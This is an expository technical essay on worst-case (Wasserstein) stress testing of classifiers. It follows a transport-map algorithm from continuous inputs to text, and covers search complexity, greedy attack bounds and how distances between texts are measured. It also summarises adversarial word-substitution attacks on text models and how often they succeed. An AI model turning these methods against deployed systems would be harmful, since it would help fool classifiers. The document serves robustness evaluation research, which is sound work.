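In step 2, the gradient of the loss pushes the particle towards higher loss, and the second term pulls it back towards its data point, more strongly the further it has moved. Suppose the loss is v², γ = 0.25, η = 0.1 and the data point is at 1. Then the push is 2v and the pull is 4(v − 1).

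| Update | Position before | Push, 2v | Pull, 4(v − 1) | Position after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 1.36 |
| 3 | 1.36 | 2.72 | 1.44 | 1.488 |

Each update removes a fifth of the remaining distance to 2, where both forces equal 4. A particle that starts at x approaches 2x in the same way, so the limiting map is T(x) = 2x. This agrees with the earlier normal-distribution example, where γ = 2 gave a stretch factor of 2 and a radius of 1. The tester chooses γ, then computes the radius as the root-mean-square distance the particles have moved.

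Step 4 is ordinary regression, in which the network learns to reproduce pairs (xᵢ, vᵢ). Training can begin before the particles settle, because their intermediate positions already teach the network to move inputs in roughly the right direction. Once trained, the network moves a new input in one pass, whereas a flow has to follow the velocities in small stages. With the numerical method that Xu and colleagues describe, a flow with three blocks of three time intervals each would take 36 network evaluations per input.

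Cheng and colleagues included step 3 because they designed the algorithm to train a robust model. A stress test of a finished model would omit this step, because changing the weights would change the model being tested. The particles would then climb a fixed surface, and the network would learn where they end up.

### The convergence theorem

The main theorem in the 2025 paper covers steps 2 and 3 when the algorithm uses the whole distribution P instead of a sample. It makes two main assumptions. One is that the loss is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most a fixed multiple of any change in the weights or the input. The other concerns the penalised loss of a single input, h(v) = ℓ(θ, v) − |v − x|²/(2γ). For every θ and almost every x, it must have exactly one maximiser and satisfy a Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) condition, which requires some μ > 0 such that

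$$\tfrac12|\nabla h(v)|^2\ \ge\ \mu\,\big(\max h-h(v)\big)\quad\text{for every } v.$$

Under the PL condition, the slope can be small only where h is close to its maximum, so h can't have lower peaks or plateaus, where the slope would be zero. Concavity would also rule out lower peaks, but the PL condition is weaker because it lets h curve upwards in places. In the worked example, h(v) = v² − 2(v − 1)² has its maximum of 2 at v = 2, and the condition holds with μ = 2.

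Cheng and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions and with suitable step sizes and a worst-case penalised loss that is bounded below, the algorithm reaches an approximate stationary point in a number of steps proportional to 1/ε². At that point, the gradient of the worst-case penalised loss with respect to the weights and the root-mean-square gradient over the particles are both at most ε.

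In a stress test, θ is fixed, and the PL condition implies that a particle's distance from its best destination is at most the size of its gradient divided by μ. A particle with a small enough gradient is therefore close to the true worst case for that γ, not just to a stationary point. Under these assumptions, a tester can tell from the gradients alone at most how far the particles are from the worst case, but it is hard to know whether a neural network's loss satisfies them.

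The PL condition holds with μ = 1/γ − ρ if γ is less than 1/ρ, where ρ is the most that the loss curves upwards in any direction. The certificate of Sinha and colleagues has the same threshold. A tester still has to know ρ to check that γ is small enough.

Cheng and colleagues say that their theory applies to every value of γ, but above the threshold it applies only because they assume the PL condition. With the loss v² and γ = 0.5, which is a transport penalty of 1, there is no maximum, as in the normal-distribution example, and the theorem does not apply. The particle that started at 1 moves 0.2 further with every update and never converges. For a classifier whose loss levels off, a particle may instead stop at a local maximum below the highest one. Cheng and colleagues describe the algorithm's result at large γ as a local solution, so global optimality is not guaranteed where the single-loop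 method was supposed to help most.

Requiring a unique maximiser also limits the shape of the map. Under the assumptions, two nearby inputs cannot end up further apart than 1/(γμ) times their original distance (twice as far, in the worked example). The theorem therefore excludes some worst-case maps. For example, if a model makes errors on very small and very large values of some measurement but is correct in between, the worst-case map lowers inputs just below the midpoint and raises those just above it, so two nearly identical inputs end up far apart. A continuous transport network could only approximate this map, and it would send some inputs near the midpoint to intermediate values, where the model makes no errors. Cheng and colleagues call the pointwise PL condition somewhat strong and suggest that a version averaged over P might be enough, or that the maximisers could form a bounded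 set.

They also prove results for the problem in the opposite order, where the best model is chosen for each shifted distribution. These results don't require the PL condition on the particles. One of the theorems instead requires the average loss over the moved particles to be strongly convex in the weights throughout the run, and it guarantees only that the resulting map is an approximate stationary point.

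The theory leaves out two further sources of error. Cheng and colleagues leave the effect of having a finite sample to future work, and they prove results only for the exact map, not for the transport network that produces every new worst-case input in practice. A tester can partly address this by applying the network to fresh inputs from P and measuring the average loss and the average squared move. Even if the network is inaccurate, the average loss gives a lower bound, up to sampling error, on the worst-case loss at the radius set by the average squared move, but it does not give a certificate.

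### Experiments on points and images

In the simplest experiment, Cheng and colleagues drew 200 points from a square and fitted a logistic curve to a bell-shaped response. They compared their single-loop algorithm with a nested method. At γ = 0.5, both reached the same stationary point, the single loop in 751 updates and the nested method in 752. The nested method used 1,078 gradient evaluations, compared with 751 for the single loop, because its inner searches require extra evaluations. At γ = 1, the single loop took 640 updates and the nested method took 643, and the nested method again used more evaluations.

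A saving of about 30% is useful but not large, and it mostly comes from the start of the run, when the nested method needed up to eight evaluations per point. Later, each search began at the previous solution and the average fell to about one, which made the two methods nearly identical. The step sizes seem to have mattered more. With the particles' step halved and the model's step doubled, the single loop converged in 373 updates at γ = 0.5 and 315 at γ = 1. The convergence proof uses a much smaller step for the model than for the particles, so these runs were well outside the conditions it covers.

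This problem is also easy, because the loss, averaged over the particles, was convex in the model's weights in every case checked. The experiment shows that the algorithm can match a careful nested search, but it doesn't test what happens when the penalised loss has many peaks.

For images, Cheng and colleagues trained one autoencoder on MNIST's 60,000 training images to produce codes of 32 numbers, and another on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images to produce codes of 256 numbers. They ran the algorithm on the codes of 1,000 MNIST images and 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, for 20,000 batches. The classifier was a small network that took the codes, rather than the images, as input. The transport network was given each image's class as well as its code, so it in effect learned a separate map for each class.

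On MNIST, with batches of 100 to 1,000 images, the particles' gradients and the transport network's error fell steadily and at about the same rate, which supports training both at once. The theorem does not cover momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, but adding it sped up convergence. The results on CIFAR-10 were similar.

There is less evidence on new inputs. Cheng and colleagues applied the transport network to test images and decoded several points along the path from each original code to its destination. For each of five digit classes, they show the test image whose pixels changed most. These digits gradually turn into shapes that the classifier assigns to another class. They also found the most similar training image and decoded the path to its particle, and the two paths look alike. This suggests that the network did more than memorize the training points. But the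 comparison is visual, covers selected images, and doesn't include an error rate or average loss on the moved test set.

The pictures are also not strictly a stress test of the original classifier, whose predictions appear beside them. The algorithm updated the classifier while moving the particles, so the images were worst cases for a model that had adapted to them. A search against the original classifier might have found images on which it does worse. As with FlowDRO, it is unclear whether a digit that has turned into another shape should keep its old label.

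Both groups moved images through a learned latent space even though pixel values are already continuous. Cheng and colleagues explain that straight-line distance between latent codes is more meaningful than distance between pixels, and that the space allows smooth changes from one image to another. But the result then depends on the autoencoder, which defines the units of the radius, so a radius of 1 in one latent space cannot be compared with a radius of 1 in another. Text has no equivalent of pixel values, so a map of this kind could move a text continuously only through a learned space.

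## What fails when the inputs are tokens, and what survives?

The duality argument needs only a loss for each input and a ground cost between inputs, so it works unchanged for texts. The transport map is harder to carry over. At a fixed radius, a map may fall short of the worst case, but the shortfall vanishes as the test set grows. Discrete tokens also disrupt the gradient steps that Cheng and colleagues use to find the map and the continuity that lets them apply it to new inputs. A larger test set does not fix either of these problems.

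### Duality on a set of texts

Let the possible inputs be all token sequences up to some maximum length. Let the ground cost be the edit distance, which is the least number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. A transport kernel is then a finite table, in which the entry k(z|x) is the share of text x's probability that goes to text z. The worst-case problem is

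$$\max_k\ \sum_x P(x)\sum_z k(z|x)\,\ell(z)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_x P(x)\sum_z k(z|x)\,c(x,z)\le\delta,$$

where the entries are non-negative and each row sums to 1. The expected loss and the budget are both linear in k, so this is a linear program, and the standard duality theorem for linear programs gives the same formula as before.

Some complications of the continuous case disappear. Different texts are at least one edit apart, so every loss is continuous and the error region has no boundary that needs a special convention. A worst-case distribution always exists, because probability cannot keep moving to ever more distant texts. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn remark that worst-case problems over a Wasserstein ball become much simpler when the uncertain quantity can take only finitely many values. For text, though, the table is far too large to write down, so the linear program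 is mainly useful for proofs.

The penalised problem, in which a transport penalty with weight λ replaces the radius, also keeps a deterministic solution. It moves each text x, independently of the others, to a text z that maximises ℓ(z) − λc(x,z). Any fixed rule, such as alphabetical order, can break ties. This gives a map without requiring Brenier's theorem or a density. Without a density, a map cannot produce some distributions over texts, but splitting a text's probability cannot raise the penalised value, so restricting the problem to maps does not change the maximum.

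### Four reviews and a fixed radius

Suppose a test set consists of four equally likely film reviews. A model classifies all of them correctly, but its predictions flip after 1, 1, 2 and 3 edits, respectively. An average budget of 0.75 edits per review allows three edits in total.

A map has to change a review completely or leave it alone. With three edits, it can flip both one-edit reviews, but the remaining edit is not enough to flip either of the other two, so its highest possible error rate is 50%. A kernel can flip both one-edit reviews and then use the remaining edit to move half the probability of the two-edit review, which raises the error rate to 62.5%.

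The dual confirms that no distribution in the ball does worse. The quantity to minimise is

$$0.75\lambda+\tfrac14\big[2\max(0,1-\lambda)+\max(0,1-2\lambda)+\max(0,1-3\lambda)\big].$$

At λ = 0.5 this equals 0.375 + 0.25 = 0.625. The gain from flipping the two-edit review then equals the penalty for the edits, so splitting the review's probability mass between its original and flipped versions doesn't reduce the total.

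| Average budget, in edits | Worst error rate with a map | Worst error rate with a kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 25% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 50% | 62.5% |
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 1.25 | 75% | 83.3% |
| 1.5 | 75% | 91.7% |
| 1.75 | 100% | 100% |

The two columns agree whenever the radius allows exactly enough edits to flip a whole number of reviews, starting with those that need the fewest. The penalised problem also produces these radii. For example, any penalty between 1/3 and 1/2 flips three reviews with an average of one edit. So a tester who sets a penalty and then reports the average number of edits gets the exact worst case for that radius without a kernel. Splitting matters only when the radius is fixed at a value between these.

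Gao and Kleywegt's result for samples carries over, so with n equally weighted texts, at most one needs splitting. At the minimising λ, if each text moves to its lowest-cost best destination, the average cost is at most δ. If λ is zero, this already solves the problem. If λ is positive, we can switch the texts one at a time to their highest-cost best destinations. The average ends at δ or above, so it must reach or cross δ when one of the texts switches. Splitting that text between its two destinations makes the average exactly δ, and every other text has a single destination. All of these destinations are optimal in the penalised problem, so the result attains the dual value.

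The split text carries a weight of 1/n. Sending all of that weight to the nearer destination turns the kernel into a map that stays within budget, and lowers the error rate by at most 1/n. With 1,000 reviews, that is 0.1 percentage points, whereas the standard error of a 50% error rate is about 1.6 points.

This assumes that no text has much more weight than the others. If a one-word greeting made up 5% of the messages to a chatbot, a map would have to send every copy to the same place, and the gap could be as large as 5 points. A tester can avoid this by treating the copies as separate test items, which the map can then send to different places.

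### A gradient step from a token lands on no token

One way to try the small uphill steps of Cheng and colleagues' algorithm on tokens is to represent each token as a one-hot vector, which has a coordinate for every token in the vocabulary and is 1 at its own token and 0 elsewhere. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) represents a text as a matrix with one such column per token, so each substitution changes one column by a vector of length √2. Every token is therefore the same distance from every other, and there is no closer token to move to.

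A step of length 0.1 ends at a vector that represents no token. Rounding to the nearest token returns the original token whenever the step is shorter than √2/2 (about 0.71), so a search that rounds after each small step never leaves the original token.

The gradient can also mispredict the change in loss when a step is long enough to reach another token. If the gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance, the error can be up to L/2 times the squared length of the step. In continuous space, shortening the step can make this error arbitrarily small. A token substitution always has a squared length of 2, so the error can be as large as L.

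The convergence theorem has the same difficulty. Its smoothness assumption and its Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) condition, which rules out lower peaks, both concern the gradient with respect to the input, and a loss defined only on texts has no such gradient. A network also computes a loss for vectors between tokens, and the conditions might hold there, but reaching the peak in that continuous space would not by itself identify the best token. Suppose the penalised loss at a point (u, v) is −u² − 100v², which satisfies the PL condition and peaks at (0, 0). If the only tokens are at (0, 0.5) and (3, 0), the first is much closer to the peak but has the lower value, −25 compared with −9.

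A discrete replacement for the PL condition would require every text except the best to have a neighbour, one edit away, with a higher penalised loss. The review that takes two edits to flip violates this condition. With a penalty of 0.4 per edit, making both edits gives a penalised loss of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, compared with 0 for leaving the review unchanged. Making only one edit gives −0.4, so a search that makes one edit at a time and accepts only improvements stops immediately. A graded loss such as cross-entropy may rise after the first edit and guide the search, but this is not guaranteed.

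### Why gradient flow fails on a discrete space

Zhu and Xie take another approach and move the distribution itself along a Wasserstein gradient flow. This is a path of distributions that always moves in the direction of steepest improvement, with steepness measured in the order-2 Wasserstein distance. The path must have a finite speed.

Take two texts a and b at distance d(a,b), and let the share of probability on b grow from 0 to 1. The distribution at time t is (1 − t)a + tb. To get from time s to time t, a share |t − s| of the probability must cross from a to b. The average squared distance is |t − s| d(a,b)², so

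$$W_2\big((1-t)a+tb,\ (1-s)a+sb\big)=d(a,b)\sqrt{|t-s|}.$$

Moving 1% of the probability from a to b covers a tenth of the full distance, and moving 0.01% covers a hundredth. Between times s and t, distance divided by time is $d(a,b)/\sqrt{|t-s|}$, which grows without limit as the interval shrinks, so the path has infinite speed. In continuous space, all the probability could move together through the points between a and b at the finite speed $d(a,b)$, but there are no texts between a and b.

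*Gradient flows of the entropy for finite Markov chains* (Maas, 2011) studies Markov chains, which are processes that jump at random between states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. It shows that when a chain has two states, its drift towards equilibrium has infinite speed in the order-2 distance, so the drift is not the gradient flow of any objective in that metric. It also shows that the only constant-speed shortest paths are those that stay still. On any constant-speed shortest path, the probability of each state must change in proportion to the square of the elapsed time. If we divide the path into k equal pieces, the probability changes by at most a constant divided by k² on each piece, and so by at most that constant divided by k over the whole path. Since k can be as large as we like, the probability never changes.

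A standard Jordan-Kinderlehrer-Otto step can get stuck when the inputs are tokens. The step maximises expected loss minus W₂²/(2τ), where W₂ is the Wasserstein distance from the current distribution and τ is the step size. Suppose all the probability starts on one text, a. Moving a share r to another text, b, raises the expected loss by r times the difference in loss and raises the penalty by r·d(a,b)²/(2τ). Both amounts are proportional to r, so the best step moves everything or nothing. If the texts are one edit apart and their losses differ by 1, nothing moves when τ is below 0.5, however often the step is repeated. Smaller steps would normally follow the flow more accurately, but here they prevent any movement.

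Maas constructs a different metric in which gradient flow does exist. It needs a Markov chain that can reach every state from every other and is reversible, meaning that in equilibrium it crosses each link equally often in both directions. Let K(x,y) be the chance of stepping from x to y, let π be the equilibrium distribution, and let ρ(x) be the current probability of x divided by π(x). The squared distance between two distributions is the least value of

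$$\frac12\int_0^1\sum_{x,y}\big(\psi_t(x)-\psi_t(y)\big)^2K(x,y)\,\theta\big(\rho_t(x),\rho_t(y)\big)\,\pi(x)\,dt$$

over all paths between them. The potential ψ sets how fast probability flows along each link. The function θ is the logarithmic mean, θ(s,t) = (s − t)/(ln s − ln t), so the cost of a flow depends on how much probability is already at both ends of the link.

In this metric, the chain's drift towards equilibrium is the gradient flow of relative entropy. For small changes, distance is also proportional to the amount of probability moved. For example, if a chain switches between two states with probability 1/2 and starts from equal probabilities, moving 1% of the probability covers a distance of about 0.02, and moving 0.01% covers about 0.0002. For the same moves between points 2 apart, the order-2 distances are 0.2 and 0.02.

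*Characterisation of gradient flows on finite state Markov chains* (2014) shows that other metrics besides this one work when there are three or more states, and that the construction requires reversibility. *Wasserstein geometry of nonnegative measures on finite Markov chains I* (2026) extends the approach to measures whose total mass can change, again on finite reversible chains.

The replacement metric does not fix the stress test, because a radius in it is no longer an average number of edits. Moving one text's probability also changes how much moving another's adds to the distance, so the argument for splitting the problem into one search per text no longer applies. In addition, the smooth part of Maas's geometry contains only distributions that give every state positive probability, but a test sample gives nearly every possible text zero probability.

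### From the sample to new texts

The transport network of Cheng and colleagues relies on the worst-case map being continuous. For texts, this condition rules nothing out, because two different texts are always at least one edit apart, which makes every function from texts to texts continuous. Even if we know the most harmful edit to "I love this movie", a continuous map could send "I loved this movie" to any text.

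In *Categorical Schrödinger Bridge Matching*, Ksenofontov and Korotin (2025) describe a similar gap in research on learning to transport one data set into another. Most of the methods they review assume a continuous space. Some rely on stochastic differential equations, and others on squared distance between vectors. Other solvers match one finite sample to another. Researchers have extended these to inputs outside the sample, but only in continuous space, and Ksenofontov and Korotin call it an open question whether the same can be done for discrete data.

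A network can still learn to edit texts it has not seen. But it has to learn from training which texts are similar, so a tester must measure the loss on new texts to find out whether the edits are still harmful.

### The size of the search

Without a usable map, the tester has to search the possible edits of each text separately. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 50-token text has 50 × 49,999 single substitutions, or about 2.5 million. It has about 3 × 10¹² double substitutions, because there are 1,225 ways to choose two positions. At an assumed 10,000 model evaluations per second, testing all the single substitutions takes about four minutes, the double ones about ten years and the triple ones nearly eight million years.

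The transport penalty, λ per edit, limits how many edits the search must consider. With a 0-or-1 loss, causing an error raises the loss by at most 1, so making 1/λ or more edits cannot beat leaving the text alone. At λ = 0.5, only single edits matter. A 50-token text has about 5 million of them, including insertions and deletions. If the four reviews were that long, checking all their single edits would take about 20 million evaluations, or just over half an hour at the same speed, and would prove that the worst-case error rate at radius 0.75 is at most 62.5%.

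At an average budget of 1.5 edits, the same penalty per edit gives a looser bound of 100%, while the true worst case is 91.7%. The best penalty at this budget is 1/3, and an exhaustive search with that penalty must also check texts with two edits.

### How hard the search is in general

Complexity theory suggests that no algorithm can avoid this growth for every network. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would also give fast methods for a large class of problems that most computer scientists believe have none. A method is fast in this sense if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size.

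In *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018) study the search most relevant here. Each word has a list of permitted replacements, and the attacker may change at most m words to raise the model's score for a chosen wrong class. They prove that finding the best choice is NP-hard, even for some classifiers whose score is a convex function. Their proof uses the subset-sum problem, which is to decide whether some of a given list of numbers add up to an exact target. For example, if each replacement adds a number to a total and the classifier fails only at one particular total, then attacking it means solving subset sum.

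Even measuring how far one input is from an error can be hard. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) analyzes how hard it is to decide, for inputs made of yes-or-no features, whether flipping at most k of them can change the classification. The problem can be solved quickly for perceptrons, which compare a weighted sum with a threshold, but it is NP-complete for networks with several layers (NP-hard, though a proposed answer is quick to check). The four-reviews example took these distances, 1, 1, 2 and 3, as given.

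In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove a related result for transformers, the architecture behind most language models. Even for a single query and answer, it is NP-complete to decide whether some prompt of limited length, placed before the query, brings a fixed transformer's loss on the required answer below a given level. The prompt can contain any tokens, so the theorem does not directly cover limited edits to an existing text, but it shows that the transformer's structure does not make searches over tokens easy in general.

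All these theorems concern the hardest cases, and a trained model may be easier to attack. They also let the number of edits grow with the input. If the number of edits stays at two, exhaustive search counts as fast in theory, even though it is useless in practice because it takes ten years per text.

The worst case can be easy to compute even when the inputs are discrete. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) studies a single attention head, the part of a transformer that averages information from different tokens, weighting each by how well it matches a query. If each token has a list of permitted substitutes, the exact worst case of a chosen linear function of the head's output can be computed efficiently. If the tokens instead vary continuously within boxes and the query varies too, finding the worst case is NP-hard even with only two tokens.

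A short calculation shows why lists help. With the query fixed, the output is a weighted average, $\sum_j e^{s_j}h_j\big/\sum_j e^{s_j}$, where $s_j$ is token j's match with the query and $h_j$ is the value it contributes. This exceeds a number r exactly when

$$\sum_j e^{s_j}(h_j-r)>0.$$

For a given r, we can choose the best substitute at each position independently, and repeating this for different values of r finds the worst case. If the query token can change too, we repeat the calculation for each of its substitutes. We can't choose substitutes independently in a whole model, because later layers combine the outputs of many heads nonlinearly.

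### What approximate searches guarantee

A greedy search repeatedly makes the single change that does the most harm. Let f(S) be the highest score an attacker can reach by changing only the words in a set S. The function f is submodular if it has diminishing returns, meaning that adding a word to S never helps more when S is larger. Lei and colleagues note that when f is submodular, greedy search reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible score. Dividing the greedy score by 0.63 then gives an upper bound on the score of any attack with the same number of changes.

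They prove submodularity for two simplified networks. One is a convolutional network without its softmax layer, whose filters read separate groups of words and whose output weights are non-negative. For this network, the proof also assumes that the attacker uses only replacements that don't lower any filter's response. The other is a recurrent network with a single hidden unit, positive weights and a concave activation function. Neither is close to a modern language model. Computing f also requires a search over every combination of replacements for the words in S.

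With a 0-or-1 loss, submodularity fails for any text where flipping the model's prediction takes at least two changes. In the two-edit review, either change alone leaves the loss at 0, but after one of them, the other raises it to 1.

Graded scores can fail too, because a substitution's effect can depend on which other words have changed. *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with BERT, an early transformer, trained on IMDB film reviews. One substitution raises the predicted probability of the "negative" label by 2.92 × 10⁻⁶ on its own, but by 4.77 × 10⁻⁶ after another word has changed to "cinema". These effects are tiny, but they are larger in a BERT example from *Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization* (2021), where one substitution gains 0.0024 with fewer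 other changes in place and 0.0281 with more.

Liu and colleagues propose a local search that can add, undo or exchange substitutions. It stops when no single change improves the score. If the score is submodular, the search's final score is at least a third of the optimum, or half if some word has more than two candidate substitutes. Without submodularity, the bound weakens by an amount that depends on how far the score is from submodular, and finding that amount requires another search over sets of substitutions. In their experiments, the local search consistently succeeded more often than a greedy search that could only add substitutions.

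The choice of search method can greatly affect the result. Lei and colleagues compared three methods on a convolutional text classifier, allowing each to replace up to 20% of the words. The gradient method predicts the effect of every replacement from the gradient at the original text, which reduces the problem to adding up separate scores. The greedy method changes one word at a time, running the model on each candidate. Their own method uses the gradient only to pick five promising words, then tries the combinations of replacements for those five. The table shows how often each attack succeeded.

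| Texts | Gradient only | Greedy | Gradient-guided greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 12.8% | 28.4% | 45.4% |
| Emails | 3.4% | 24.9% | 45.3% |
| Yelp reviews | 9.1% | 45.0% | 55.9% |

Part of the gap between the two greedy methods may arise because the classifier randomly switched off 5% of its units during the test. Lei and colleagues point out that this noise can hide the effect of changing one word. The gradient method's poor results also fit the earlier argument that a substitution is too large a change for a linear prediction to be accurate. On the emails, a tester who used only the gradient method would have found fewer than a tenth of the failures that the gradient-guided search found with the same limit on changes.

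## How should the distance between two texts be measured?

The ground cost, which sets the distance between two texts, determines which shifts a Wasserstein ball contains, so a stress test is only as meaningful as its ground cost. If the ground cost between any two different texts is 1, a budget of δ lets a share δ of the texts turn into a text the model gets wrong. Every model that fails on at least one text then gets the same increase in its error rate, so the test doesn't separate fragile models from solid ones. *TPO* (2026), a method for training language models on human preferences, uses this all-or-nothing cost between groups of data because groups have no natural geometry. Texts have several geometries, which give different distances between the same two texts.

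### Three sentences and five distances

"The film was not good" reverses the meaning of the review "The film was good", while "I liked the movie" roughly keeps it. A suitable ground cost would put the paraphrase much closer to the review than the negation is, but none of the common distances does so reliably.

Hamming distance counts the positions at which two sequences of equal length differ. If we compare word by word, the paraphrase is at distance 4 from the original. The negation has five words, which is not the same length as the original, so the Hamming distance between them is undefined, and a test based on this distance can never include the negation.

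Edit distance allows insertions and deletions too. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, define it recursively. If one text is empty, the distance is the length of the other. If both start with the same symbol, we drop that symbol from both. Otherwise,

$$d(S,S')=1+\min\{d(S_{2:},S'),\ d(S,S'_{2:}),\ d(S_{2:},S'_{2:})\},$$

where $S_{2:}$ is S without its first symbol. The three options are a deletion, an insertion and a substitution. If the symbols are words, the negation is at distance 1 and the paraphrase at distance 4. If they are characters, the distances are 4 (three letters and a space) and 14.

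The distance between two texts depends on the unit used. "Good" and "terrible" differ by 1 word and 8 characters, whereas "now showing" and "not showing" differ by 1 in both. The distance also depends on which operations are permitted. For film reviews averaging 231 words, *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) reports figures that imply about $10^{14}$ texts within two word substitutions of a typical review, and roughly three times as many within two edits of any kind.

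An embedding distance compares the vectors that a model computes for whole texts, usually as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them, so the distance depends on the model. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compared the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with its negation and with a paraphrase that people had rated 0.96 out of 1 for similarity. The negation was closer to the original sentence than the paraphrase was in eight of nine embedding models, and equally close in the ninth.

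Word mover's distance, which Kusner and colleagues introduced in 2015, is a Wasserstein distance between the words of a single pair of texts. *Speeding up Word Mover's Distance and its variants* (2019) describes it as moving earth from the words of one text to the words of the other, where the amount moved is multiplied by the distance between the two words' embeddings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "film" is 0.3 from "movie", "good" is 0.8 from "liked", and all other pairs of different words are 1 apart. Each word of the original carries a quarter of the weight, so its distance from the paraphrase is (0 + 0.3 + 0.8 + 1)/4 = 0.525. Each word of the negation carries a fifth, so the four shared words together send a fifth of the weight to "not", which gives a distance of 0.2. If the software first discards common function words, and "not" is among them, that distance is zero.

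| Distance from the original | To the negation | To the paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Hamming, over words | undefined | 4 |
| Edit, over words | 1 | 4 |
| Edit, over characters | 4 | 14 |
| Word mover's (invented word distances) | 0.2 | 0.525 |
| Cosine, nine models, on Cao's sentences | 0.03 to 0.07 | 0.05 to 0.18 |

Word mover's distance also ignores word order. With one fixed vector per word, "the dog bit the man" is at distance zero from "the man bit the dog", so even a ball of radius zero around one sentence contains the other. Vectors that depend on context help only a little. *Improving word mover's distance by leveraging self-attention matrix* (2022) describes two sentence comparisons that get the same distance with fixed vectors and distances of 9.17 and 9.26 with vectors from the last layer of BERT.

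### When the edit changes the right answer

Suppose a classifier is perfect and the test set consists of short positive reviews like the one above. Inserting "not" takes one word edit, so an average budget of 0.25 edits per review lets the search negate a quarter of the reviews. The classifier correctly classifies these as negative, but their labels in the test are still positive, so the measured error rate is 25%.

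*Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) follows Bai and colleagues in setting an infinite ground cost between different labels. This stops the search from changing a text's label, but the search can still rewrite the text until the label is no longer correct.

Human studies suggest that this happens often. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) examined two attacks that replace words with supposed synonyms, TextFooler and GeneticAttack. People rated whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale where 3 means "not sure" and 4 means "agree". TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70. In one review, TextFooler had changed "riveting" to "baffling" and "ride" to "motorbike". Morris and colleagues think earlier studies got better ratings partly because they asked how similar the texts were, and people may call two sentences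 similar when only a few words differ, even if the meaning has changed. Edit distance also treats such sentences as close.

In a larger study, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) asked 378 people to label the sentiment of original and altered reviews from three collections. Nine word-replacement attacks had produced the altered reviews, all of which had fooled a classifier. Participants disagreed with the original label on 28.14% of the altered reviews, but they also disagreed on 11.22% of the unaltered ones, so the attacks don't account for all of the disagreement. If people misread altered reviews as often as unaltered ones, the attacks changed the sentiment of about 22% of the altered reviews.

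People agreed with the original label on 87.5% of the texts from one attack, about as often as for unaltered reviews, but on only 55.4% of those from BAE and CLARE, which is close to guessing. Both attacks choose replacement words using a masked language model, which predicts a hidden word from its surroundings. They can therefore change "The film was good" to "The film was bad", because "bad" fits the context as well as "good".

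Dyrmishi and colleagues also found no correlation between the number of altered words and agreement with the original label. A smaller radius would therefore not have prevented the flipped labels, at least within the range they studied. Their texts had at most 50 words, and the task was always to classify sentiment, which can depend on one word. The share of flipped labels may be lower for longer texts or for tasks such as sorting news by topic.

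A tester can still get a valid result by having people read the texts the search found and restoring the original version of any text whose label no longer fits. Restoring texts only reduces the distance from the original distribution, so the resulting distribution is still in the ball. If the readers make no mistakes, its error rate is a lower bound on the worst-case error rate.

### One string, many token sequences

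A tokenizer always splits a given text in the same way, called the canonical tokenisation, but its vocabulary usually permits other splits. "Unlikely" could be split into "un" and "likely", or "unlike" and "ly". An eight-letter word has up to $2^7 = 128$ splits, and *Broken Tokens?* (2025) points out that the number of alternatives grows exponentially with the length of the text.

An edit distance over tokens therefore puts the two versions of "unlikely" 2 apart, although a reader sees the same word. It can also exaggerate small changes, because a single typo may split a common word from one token into three or four.

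*Broken Tokens?* finds that language models are generally robust to alternative splits of a text, but *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) finds that this depends on the language. The 2026 paper compares a model's outputs across different splits of the same text, so any difference comes from tokenisation alone. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) reports that the canonical split is in practice the most likely one, and that its probability is close to the text's total probability over all splits.

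For a stress test, the simplest fix is to measure distance on the text itself, before the model's tokenizer splits it. Huang and colleagues do this by counting edits to space-separated words, whatever tokenizer the classifier uses. If a search works on tokens directly, the tester should convert its result back into text and tokenize it again before counting an error. Otherwise the tester may count a failure on a token sequence that no typed message could produce.

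### The blind spots of an embedding

Cao repeated the polar bear comparison on the training part of a standard collection of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. For pairs rated as unrelated (0 to 0.2), the models put a sentence closer to its own negation than to its partner in 99.27% of cases. The figure was 51.57% for roughly equivalent pairs (0.6 to 0.8) and about 23% even for near-perfect paraphrases (0.8 to 1). Cao suggests this happens because similarity ratings in this field mainly reflect topic, and a negation keeps the topic.

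*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) lists cosine distances of 0.05 to 0.2 as the budget for paraphrasing. With a fixed budget of 0.1, the negation in Cao's sentences would be within range under all nine models, but the paraphrase would be within range under only three. At 0.2, both would be within range under all nine. The scale also differs between models, since one family gave even unrelated sentences similarities between 0.6 and 1.

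The problem is worse in a worst-case search than these averages suggest, because the search looks for texts with a high loss and a small distance. These are often texts whose meaning has changed in a way the embedding does not reflect.

Some repairs target negation directly. Cao gives more weight to the embedding coordinates that separate negations from paraphrases, without retraining the model. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) instead fine-tunes the embedding model on examples written by a larger language model. Both fix a known weakness, but the worst-case search may still find others.

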